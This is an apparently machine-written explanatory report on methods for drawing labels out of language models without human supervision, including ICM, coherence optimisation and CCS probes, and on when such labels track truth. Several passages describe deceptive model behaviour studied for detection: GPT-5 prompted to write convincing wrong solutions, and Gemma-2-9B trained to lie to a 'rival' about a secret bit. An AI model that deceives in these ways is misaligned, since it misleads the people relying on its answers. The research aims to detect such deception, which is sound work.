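In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues applied ICM to chatbot training. For each of 5,000 pairs of responses, ICM used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label the claim that one response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The researchers trained a reward model, which scores responses, on these labels, and then used its scores to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. They trained a second chatbot the same way, but with a reward model trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

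The data was too long to fit into one prompt, so this experiment used a variant of ICM. The program splits the claims into several parts. For each part, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all the other parts, then uses that copy to relabel the part left out. Where labels conflict, the program keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to fit it. It then repeats the process with the new labels.

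A reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, then scored the two assistants. Their average scores were about equal, but the one trained without human labels did better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were higher quality on tasks with clear right answers. The scores are limited evidence of how the assistants compare, because they are only a proxy for correctness and the scoring model may make the same mistakes as either assistant's reward model.

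A direct test of the reward models was less favourable to ICM. On RewardBench, a benchmark that checks which of two responses a reward model prefers, a model trained on 5,000 pairs with ICM labels averaged 79 percent accuracy. This was better than a model trained on 512 human labels, but worse than one trained on human labels for all 5,000 pairs. Much of the difference came from two difficult parts of the benchmark, on chat and mathematics, where the model trained on 5,000 human labels was right 66 percent of the time and most of the others did little better than chance. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM labels did slightly better than the same number of human labels. Human labels apparently help more once a model is strong enough to learn something new from them.

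### Where the errors fall

ICM's labels contain mistakes, but a model trained on them does almost as well as one trained on gold labels. To test whether this is simply because some wrong labels do little harm, Wen and colleagues randomly changed some labels in a set until it was exactly as accurate as ICM's. When used as examples in a prompt, these labels gave clearly worse results than ICM's on all the tasks. They suggest that ICM's labels fit the model's concept of correctness better.

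This finding seems to conflict with the earlier experiments on majority-vote rewards, where random errors did little harm and errors that followed a rule did a lot. The number of examples and the kind of rule may explain the difference. Random errors cancel over a large training batch, but a prompt holds far fewer examples, and random mistakes there make it harder to tell which concept the labels express. ICM's errors follow the model's own idea of correctness, which is close to the right one on these tasks, whereas the length rule in the earlier experiment had nothing to do with correctness.

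Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated this test using ICM to predict how a group of people, such as the citizens of a country or the supporters of a party, would answer survey questions. The gold labels were the group's most common answers, so accuracy here measures knowledge of opinions. With Llama 3.1 70B, prompts with ICM labels were 71.7 percent accurate on questions about national opinion, and prompts with gold labels were 71.2 percent accurate. On American political questions, ICM labels gave 81.9 percent and gold labels 81.0 percent. Labels as accurate as ICM's but with random errors did about eight points worse than ICM's on both sets of questions. On national opinion, they did no better than giving the model no examples.

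ICM didn't significantly improve accuracy for Nigeria, Russia or politically independent Americans, and it reduced accuracy for Brazil. One small model, OLMo-3-7B, did worse with ICM examples than with no examples on three of four datasets. Mahbub and colleagues think ICM helps less when pretraining contains few texts about a group. For such groups, they propose asking people only the questions whose labels are hardest to predict from the others, which gave better results than asking the same number of arbitrary questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to three benchmarks of moral judgement.

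Wen and colleagues also started the search on TruthfulQA with eight wrong labels instead of eight random ones. Accuracy fell moderately, because the search revisits its early labels and can correct them. In another test, they removed the contradiction rules. This had little effect on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always gave every claim the same label. They conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the results and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of failure.

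### Simpler methods and failed replications

In later experiments, the rules mattered more. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tested ICM's components on the same datasets. They measured how much each component closed the gap between a model with no examples in its prompt and one with many gold-labelled examples.

Examples with completely random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap. Much of the benefit of examples on these tasks must come from showing the model the kind of question and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of using gold labels, so good results there are weak evidence that ICM found good labels.

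A simple procedure called consistent bootstrapping closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap. The model labels some claims without examples, a program removes contradictions by keeping the label the model is most confident in, and the results become examples for labelling the next batch. The procedure never computes mutual predictability, but probably increases it, because the model sees earlier labels when choosing new ones. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' online post about ICM was also trying to replicate it, and likewise found that consistency mattered much more than mutual predictability.

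ICM proved hard to reproduce. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with settings that the original researchers had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65 percent and fell to 60. Knowing when to stop the search would require gold labels to identify the peak. The search is also slow, because each step needs a separate calculation for every claim labelled so far. Labelling 256 claims with the 70B model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

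A more specific problem with the TruthfulQA result is that, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the program used the gold labels to determine which answers contradict each other. Under this rule, ICM had to give the same label to answers with the same gold label, which leaks some of the answers into the training labels. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. If the model confidently labels Moscow wrong, the rule also marks London and Rome wrong. These three answers can't all be true, which is another reason to reject them together. The leak probably doesn't explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rules.

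A stray space at the end of the prompts may also have made the untrained models look worse than they were, and so exaggerated the improvement. On the blog posts, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75 percent accuracy without any examples, compared with about 65 percent in the original work, though they aren't sure the space explains the difference.

The match with gold labels depends on the size of the training set. With about 30,000 training claims instead of 2,000, accuracy from fine-tuning on gold labels rose by around 10 points. The simple methods improved much less or not at all, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. A small training set mostly trains a model to use knowledge it already has, while a large one can add new knowledge, and the model's own labels are less effective for that. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size.

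### Coherence as description length

None of these experiments explains why labels that predict one another should be correct. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory. They consider a model's answers to a whole set of questions together and define their coherence as

χ = log₂ p(a₁) + log₂ p(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term is the log-probability of an answer given the answers before it. By the rules of probability, the terms sum to the log-probability of all the answers together, so the order of the questions doesn't matter. This is only approximately true for a language model, because the order of the examples in a prompt can affect its probabilities.

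χ also measures how far the answers can be compressed. A code built from the model's probabilities can store a set of answers in about −χ bits, which is their description length. Answers that follow a pattern the model knows take fewer bits to store than unrelated answers.

An example from Qiu and colleagues involves two questions: which sauce someone puts on burgers, and which sauce they dip fries in. A model gives the combinations these probabilities:

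| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Mayo is the least likely answer to each question taken separately, at 30 percent compared with 35 percent for either alternative. But mayo on both is the most probable combination. Its description length is 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup, so it is the most coherent pair of answers.

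Maximising coherence raises the chance of getting every answer right, but it can lower accuracy as this report measures it. If the model's probabilities are right, answering "mayo" twice gets both questions right 30 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for "mustard" and "ketchup". However, "mustard" and "ketchup" have a higher expected share of correct answers, at 35 percent rather than 30 percent.

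ICM's score conditions each answer on all the others, whereas coherence conditions it only on the earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues mention that philosophers have worried about circularity in this kind of two-way support, and a change to the example shows how it can arise. Suppose the model assigned a probability of only 1 percent to someone using mayo on both, and 24.75 percent to each of the other four combinations. Coherence would now favour one of those four. Mayo on both would still get a perfect score for mutual predictability, because each mayo answer makes the other certain, however unlikely the pair is.

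### Gibbs sampling

Finding the most coherent answers directly is impractical, for the same reason that ICM needs a search. Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. The program picks a question at random, removes its answer, and has the model draw a new one given its answers to all the other questions. After many repetitions, each set of answers comes up with a frequency proportional to

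2^(βχ)

The number β controls how strongly the process favours coherent answers. In the sauce example, mayo on both comes up 30 percent of the time with β = 1, about 68 percent with β = 4 and about 98 percent with β = 10. These figures assume that the process can get from any set of answers to any other. With the exact zeros in the table, it could never move from mustard and ketchup to mayo, because it changes one answer at a time and would have to pass through an impossible combination. Replacing the zeros with small positive probabilities makes the move possible, but it may still take a very long time.

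Several other methods fit this description closely. When two copies of a model debate, each rewrites its argument in response to the other's, which is Gibbs sampling with two questions. Simple bootstrapping, where a model answers questions in turn with its earlier answers as examples, approximates Gibbs sampling when β is close to 1. ICM is similar, but its two-way conditioning takes a lot of compute and works only for questions with a few possible answers, whereas Gibbs sampling can also handle free text.

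### What the theorem proves

The theory connects coherence to accuracy through a classical result about learning. Suppose someone has gold labels for N questions, chosen at random from a larger set, and a set of answers to all the questions with a description length of L bits. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on the N questions differs from the accuracy on the whole set by at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) ÷ 2N]

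With 1,000 gold labels and δ = 0.05, the limit is 11 percentage points for answers that take 10 bits to describe and 32 points for answers that take 100. Answers with a short description are less likely to fit the gold labels by luck. But the guarantee is weak for large sets of questions. If the model finds each of 10,000 labels 90 percent probable given the earlier ones, L is about 1,520 bits and the limit is uninformative because it exceeds 100 points.

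Description length depends on which model supplies the probabilities. Theorem 5.5 of the paper addresses this choice for a learner who maximises accuracy on the gold labels minus a penalty for description length. For very small δ, it gives a lower bound on the learner's accuracy of the form

terms that don't depend on the model − k × KL(D ‖ P)

Here k is a positive number, D is the distribution that the true answers come from, P is the model's distribution, and KL measures how far P is from D. The bound is highest when P is as close to D as possible. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest match available in practice, because it has learned from the largest sample.

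Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method with the highest lower bound need not be the most accurate, since methods may do far better than their bounds. The bounds also concern the worst cases, and another method could do better in typical ones. Qiu and colleagues haven't compared coherence with other penalties in an experiment, and they call such a comparison the most important next step.

The theorem leaves a larger gap for training without gold labels, because it assumes that the learner has some, and the penalty grows without limit as N approaches zero. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model's pretraining data serves as the gold labels, and they give the same answer to the worry that false beliefs could also be coherent. They conjecture that maximising coherence alone is then equivalent to what the learner in the theorem does, provided that the number of unlabelled questions is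 about right. Their argument relies on two approximations that they don't prove.

### Testing coherence on mathematics problems

Qiu and colleagues tried Gibbs sampling on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, without changing the model's parameters. Each run used 100 problems and lasted 40 rounds. In every round, the program kept some of the current answers as examples in the prompt and had the model answer the remaining problems again. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs.

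| Share of answers kept as examples | Start | Final round | Average of each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| 45% | 24.9% | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| 65% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| 85% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 34.6% |

In every condition, the model's accuracy rose, peaked after about 20 rounds on average, and then lost part of the gain. The last column somewhat exaggerates what the method can do, because it reports the best of 41 noisy measurements, which is partly luck, and nobody could identify that round without gold labels. On 200 separate problems, accuracy rose from roughly 30 to 40 percent. The model's developer reports 44.4 percent on GSM8K with a different prompt, so the method may only have recovered an ability that the starting prompt did not bring out.

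In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow set that was coherent but inaccurate, and results varied widely between runs. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing answers half the time with the current examples in the prompt and half the time with the original prompt. All the results in the table use this method. It resembles the reinforcement learning penalty for drifting from the original model, though that penalty failed to prevent collapse under majority-vote rewards.

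Another experiment shows how maximising coherence can change answers without making them truer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. When asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually wrote of "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". A single style across all 16 answers is easier to predict than two. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the clearest of three set-ups, and that the other two showed the same trend less consistently.

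They call such cases over-optimisation, where pushing coherence too far damages something else, such as accuracy or readability. It can happen when the model's probabilities differ slightly from what people want, or when a large number of unlabelled questions covers a subject that pretraining barely touched. In the second case, the possible loss of accuracy has no limit. They suggest stopping early, using fewer questions or lowering β.

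### Which model to use as the prior

Coherence can also serve as a test of answers that a different model wrote. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to difficult mathematics problems, as well as solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. They then used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to judge them. Scored one at a time, the deceptive solutions looked more probable to the small model than the honest ones. The researchers then took groups of about five solutions on related topics and measured how much more probable they were together than separately:

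log₂ p(all the solutions together) − Σ log₂ p(each solution alone)

The honest solutions scored higher by this measure. A false step that looks plausible in one solution may be inconsistent with the mathematics in the others. However, the model was prompted to write the deceptive solutions, and mistakes that a model makes unintentionally may be more consistent with its other work.

The theorem implies that the choice of judging model matters, so Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds from the Qwen3 family: pretrained models, chat models trained further on human preferences, and reasoning models trained further on problems with checkable answers. They used each judge to measure the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. They then checked whether those of the eight models with higher ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous responses,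 gave more coherent answers.

Among the smallest judges, pretrained, reasoning and chat models performed about equally. As the judges grew, the pretrained models showed the most favourable trend, followed by the reasoning models and then the chat models. Training on human preferences apparently made coherence a worse guide to quality, and training on checkable problems partly reversed this. One would expect this ranking if further training for helpfulness moves a model's probabilities away from those of true text. But the comparison is based on only eight models, and LMArena ratings measure which answers people prefer, not necessarily which are correct.

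## Consistent labellings that do not track truth

Labels can be free of contradictions and predict one another well because they follow some concept other than truth, such as what a political party believes, what a character in a story would answer, or what most people would say. A language model needs to keep track of many such points of view to predict text. This creates an identification problem, because several concepts satisfy the same rules and the rules don't determine which one a method will find.

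### Contrast-Consistent Search

Researchers first debated this problem over Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced it to find out what a model has learned even when its output is false. CCS leaves the language model unchanged. It trains a probe, a small formula that turns the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) into a probability:

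1. A program turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair: one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No".
2. The model processes both texts, and the program records the activations.
3. The program subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. This removes the most obvious difference within a pair, which is the final word.
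4. The probe computes p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true.
5. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

Each loss rules out a useless solution that the other allows.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
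|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without the confidence loss, a probe could output 0.5 for every text. Without the consistency loss, it could label every text false. The last two rows have the same total, so the loss doesn't determine which answer is right. Burns and colleagues hoped this wouldn't matter much, because they expected few features of a text other than truth to be so consistent.

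CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. The models' direct answers were 62.8 percent accurate, or 67.2 percent after an adjustment that made them give both answers equally often. A probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7 percent.

CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts, though the evidence is weak. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. But the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models, and correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way as wrongly answered ones. UnifiedQA's accuracy may therefore have fallen because the prompt was unusual, not because the answers in it were wrong.

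A simpler method, principal component analysis (PCA), did almost as well. PCA finds the direction along which data varies most. Applied to the differences between the activations in each pair, it reached 70.1 percent without using either loss. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature, one that is easy to find in the network. But if truth is the most prominent direction on these datasets, the consistency rule may contribute very little, and another feature could be more prominent on other data.

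### What the proof covers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no feature of a question. Take a feature with no connection to the answer, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and define a probe by

p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h

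The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answers indicate only whether the number of letters is even.

Their second theorem shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives any desired set of answers and has the same loss, provided the confidence loss treats high and low probabilities alike, as a corrected version does. The new probe replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the original probe's answer differs from the desired one. For example, a pair of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9.

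These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a simple probe could compute the same outputs from a real network's activations. The number of letters in a question, for example, may not correspond to any direction in those activations. Which feature a probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, so only experiments can show how often it learns the wrong one.

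### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran such experiments on three models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. In the first, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review and looked for a probe that separated positive from negative reviews. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS, PCA and a clustering method fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. PCA and clustering detected the added word instead. CCS gave mixed results across 50 random starting points, and many of its probes detected the word with 100 percent accuracy.

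Real datasets rarely contain anything this crude, so the next experiment added a person's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review, either positive or negative. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A smaller model trained further to follow instructions showed the effect as clearly only when the prompt stated her opinion much more emphatically.

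In a third experiment, Alice's opinion was only implicit. Examples in the prompt showed her classifying texts by topic. She disliked capitalism and always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies, but she classified the other texts correctly. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers for new texts about companies, while still classifying other texts well. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic.

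Probes trained on gold labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still available in the activations. The unsupervised methods had found some other feature, but it is less clear which one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that seems to follow Alice's stated opinion may only be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the text. The difference matters for explaining the result, but both features satisfy the consistency rule and neither is the review's sentiment.

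Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency rules to exclude labellings based on random words, but not those based on other people's beliefs, which a capable model can simulate and which are also mostly logically consistent. Burns had suggested that so few features would pass that researchers could inspect each one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

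### Salience and the poem test

Many concepts satisfy the consistency rules, so the outcome depends on salience, which is how readily a pretrained model picks out a concept as the basis for a set of labels. ICM, which searches for labels that predict one another, depends on salience as much as CCS does. Wen and colleagues showed ICM's dependence on salience with a task they designed to be impossible.

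"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" tested Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) on pairs of poems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and that poem was defined as the better one. Llama 3.1 70B had to judge which poem was better without any hint of this preference, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

The search can miss a labelling that would score well. The correct labels in this test were perfectly consistent, and they followed such a simple rule that a model given enough of them could probably have predicted each one easily from the rest. But nothing led the search to them, because the prompt was about quality and the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

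In the Banana experiment, the model did represent the right concept, but another one was more prominent. Developers could detect a problem like the one with the poems by checking whether the prompt states what they want. A distracting feature is harder to anticipate, especially one that people don't notice.

Other evidence suggests that truth can be the more salient concept. On TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8B Llama model but matched them with the 70B model, so truth may become more salient as models improve. However, Shrivastava and colleagues found that gold labels had leaked in that test, which weakens this evidence. They warn that simple unsupervised methods may fail where human beliefs are consistent, salient and wrong.

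### Stress tests with more salient features

Several of the same researchers then built datasets to test this warning. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because truth is the most salient feature, true and false claims are about equally common, and every claim has a definite answer.

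The experiments tested CCS, PCA and bootstrapping, which was used as a substitute for ICM because it takes less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard methods, which train a probe on gold labels for an easy task (here, deciding which of two numbers is larger) and apply it to a harder one. The models were the pretrained 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

One test of salience used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding unusual punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense of the verbs changed it by less than 2. A professor's answer would normally be good evidence,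 so part of the larger drop may reflect a reasonable assumption that was false in this dataset.

Two other datasets contained competing features from the start. One consisted of political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's labels matched it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method's labels still matched political leaning better than correctness. The other dataset contained comments from a news site. For every method except bootstrapping, labels meant to identify sexually explicit comments identified toxic comments about as well or better.

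These results go further than the poem test because here the prompt named the right concept and most methods still found another one. For the probes without gold labels, the researchers used the test labels to choose which direction meant "true", so the scores are better than a developer could expect in practice.

### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

CCS assumes that true and false claims are both common. If every claim in the training data is true, all the "Yes" texts are true and all the "No" texts are false. CCS subtracts the average of each group, which then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. This problem is realistic because, for instance, someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples.

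On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when the training set contained only correct solutions, as the argument implies. By the same argument, they should also have failed with only incorrect solutions, but they did at least as well as with balanced data. The argument evidently leaves out something about how the model represents wrong answers.

A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. Canavan and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random safe sequence higher than a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except easy-to-hard training, which doesn't use these sequences. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. A shorter account, *3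 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), adds that performance was already low with balanced data, partly because features such as answer length were more salient.

For the third challenge, they mixed the mathematics problems with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method should give confident scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. If G stands for the scores on mathematics and X for an equal mixture of both kinds of score, then

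relative confidence = ½ × variance of G ÷ variance of X

Suppose half the solutions score +1 and half −1, so the variance of G is 1. If every opinion scores 0, the variance of X is ½ and the relative confidence is 100 percent. If the opinions are also split between +1 and −1, the variance of X is 1 and the relative confidence is 50 percent.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions. Their confidence was about as high on political questions as on arithmetic. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, which is a consistent labelling even though those questions have no correct answers. Some other methods had only learned to distinguish mathematics from politics. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this last mistake is partly due to the artificial mixture of questions.

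### The proposed remedies

Canavan and colleagues tested two ways of making the methods more reliable. One adds the CCS loss on the hard task to an ordinary loss on an easy task with gold labels. The CCS loss is meant to find the concepts that matter in the hard data, and the gold labels are meant to exclude the wrong ones. The other combines the scores of 128 or 256 different probes, in case the most salient concept is wrong but a less salient one is right. They weighted each probe by how well it agreed with the others or how accurate it was on the easy task.

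Both ideas sometimes helped, but neither worked reliably. For example, combinations of PCA probes did not follow political leaning on the political statements, but they still followed toxicity on the news comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes another remedy for distracting features, which is to sort the contrast pairs into clusters with similar activations and subtract the averages within each cluster. This should remove whatever distinguishes the clusters. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement from this method when the prompt mentioned a professor's answer.

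The study didn't include fine-tuning, where ICM had its best results, and its Llama models date from 2024. Truth might be more salient in newer models. But a developer who needs these methods because nobody can supply gold labels has no direct way to check whether the resulting labels are correct. Canavan and colleagues call such errors a silent failure, because the labels look orderly and nothing reveals the mistake until it causes harm.

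### Truth and what most people say

A thought experiment shows why more unlabelled data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model represents two concepts, "true" and "what most people say", and a dataset contains 1,000 claims. The two concepts give the same label to 950 of the claims and opposite labels to the other 50, which are common misconceptions and their corrections.

Most people who accept a claim reject its negation, so labelling claims by majority opinion follows the opposite-labels rule, just as labelling them by truth does, and both labellings have a CCS loss of zero. Other rules might distinguish the two, because majority opinions on separate questions can conflict. If a third of people accept A and B, a third accept only A and a third accept only B, then most people accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A rule for conjunctions would detect this conflict. But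 the model could also represent one imaginary person whose conventional views are consistent with each other, and no logical rule would exclude those views.

Mutual predictability doesn't help identify the true labels either. Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the labels expressing common opinion and 0.4 to their expressing truth, and that, given either concept, it assigns a probability of 0.95 to each label that matches it.

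| | Labels that follow truth | Labels that follow common opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| Contradictions | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual predictability | −51.3 | −51.3 |
| Coherence in bits | −75.3 | −74.7 |

Mutual predictability is the same for labels that follow truth and labels that follow common opinion, because the model predicts each label after seeing the other 999. The two concepts differ on at least 49 of those, which is enough to show which concept the labels follow, so the model's initial preference no longer matters. Coherence, as Qiu and colleagues define it, adds the labels one at a time and counts the initial preference once. This gives common opinion a slight advantage of 0.6 bits. If the model had initially favoured truth by the same margin, truth would have scored higher.

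A search that adds one label at a time would also favour common opinion here. For the first claim on which the concepts differ, the model gives the common answer a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, so the search picks that answer. This label raises the model's probability that the labels express common opinion to 97 percent, so the search picks the common answer for the other 49 claims too.

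Qiu and colleagues' defence of coherence, that the pretrained model favours the right labels, therefore depends on which concept the model predicts from the prompt. Its training text contains both misconceptions and corrections of them. A clear prompt can help. Farquhar and colleagues got better results from Chinchilla on TruthfulQA by prompting it for literal answers free of common myths. But asking for factual correctness wasn't enough on the political statements.

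### Data that could separate them

Even gold labels on the 950 claims where the two concepts agree can't change the model's preference between them, because both concepts predict those labels equally well. A gold label on one of the other 50 claims is 19 times as probable under truth as under common opinion (0.95 ÷ 0.05). One such label raises the probability of truth from 40 to 93 percent, and a second raises it to 99.6 percent.

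Ten gold labels on claims chosen at random have a 40 percent chance of including one of these 50. Raising the chance to 90 percent takes 45 labels. Labels for easy tasks are even less useful, because most people answer easy questions correctly. This may be one reason adding easy labels did so little in the stress tests.

The label also has to come from a source whose mistakes don't follow common opinion, such as a measurement, the outcome of a forecast or a specialist who has checked the facts. An ordinary person who labels one of the 50 claims will probably give the common answer, which leads the model to assign a probability of 97 percent to the wrong concept.

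Training examples that separate truth from what a model is supposed to say can greatly affect what a probe learns. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe then learned to read the bit from the model's activations, using gold labels but only conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same. On conversations with rivals, the probe had an AUROC of 0.006, so it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, but it also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two concepts. The task was also simple, because the prompt stated the bit.

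In practice, developers don't know which claims separate the concepts. One way to look for them, used by Mahbub and colleagues, is to run ICM and then ask people about the labels the model is least sure of. In their survey experiments, rerunning ICM with just four of these answers per group held fixed substantially raised accuracy for the three groups with the worst results. The largest gain was 33 percent, for Nigeria.

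This procedure might not find the 50 claims in the thought experiment. Once the search has arrived at labels that match common opinion, the model gives every label a probability of 0.95, including the 50 wrong ones. Before the search, its confidence is 0.95 on the 950 claims and 0.59 on the other 50, so someone who chose the claims at that point could find them.

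## Whether coherence is evidence of truth

In the example of the 1,000 claims, labels that followed common opinion fitted together slightly better than labels that followed truth. Incoherence in people's beliefs is a clear sign of error, but philosophers have long debated whether coherence is a sign of truth. They call coherence truth-conducive if more of it makes a set of beliefs more likely to be true, other things equal.

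### Agreeing witnesses and coherentism

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that coherence can be evidence of truth, using the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone may be weak evidence, and the story may be improbable to begin with. But a witness who isn't telling the truth could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several such witnesses would rarely tell the same one. Their agreement can therefore make the story very probable. Lewis thought that memories support one another in the same way.

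Laurence BonJour gave coherence a larger role in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), which defends coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together with other beliefs. Coherentism responds to the old problem that if every belief needs another belief as its reason, the reasons must go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop at a belief that has none. BonJour answered that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that a single belief is justified by being part of that system. In his account, a system is more coherent if it has more and stronger inferential connections among its beliefs and fewer unexplained anomalies.

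The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two standard objections to coherentism. The isolation objection is that coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, so a coherent system might have no connection to the world. The alternative-systems objection is that for any coherent system, there are others that are equally coherent but contradict it. Reversing every true/false label in a consistent set of claims and their negations produces such a system. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, adds that a good novel may be far more coherent than reality.

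BonJour's reply relies on what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which people acquire without inferring them from anything. Someone who looks at a desk, for example, may find themselves believing that there is a red book on it. BonJour required a justified system to treat a reasonable variety of such beliefs as highly reliable. The system then has to stay coherent as new observations arrive, unlike a novelist's invented world. Olsson suspects that any justification the theory provides comes entirely from the requirement to trust spontaneous beliefs. Most other influential coherentists also give a special role to beliefs close to experience. Paul Thagard, for instance, treats coherence as accepting some claims and rejecting others so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible, much as BeliefBank's solver did, but he gives observations some acceptability of their own.

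### Ten suspects

Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Steve. The odds of his guilt start at 1 to 9, a probability of 10 percent. A witness names the culprit half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine suspects at random. The witness therefore names Steve with probability 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 if he is innocent. A report that names Steve is nine times as likely if he is guilty, so it multiplies the odds of his guilt by nine.

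| Reports that name Steve | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
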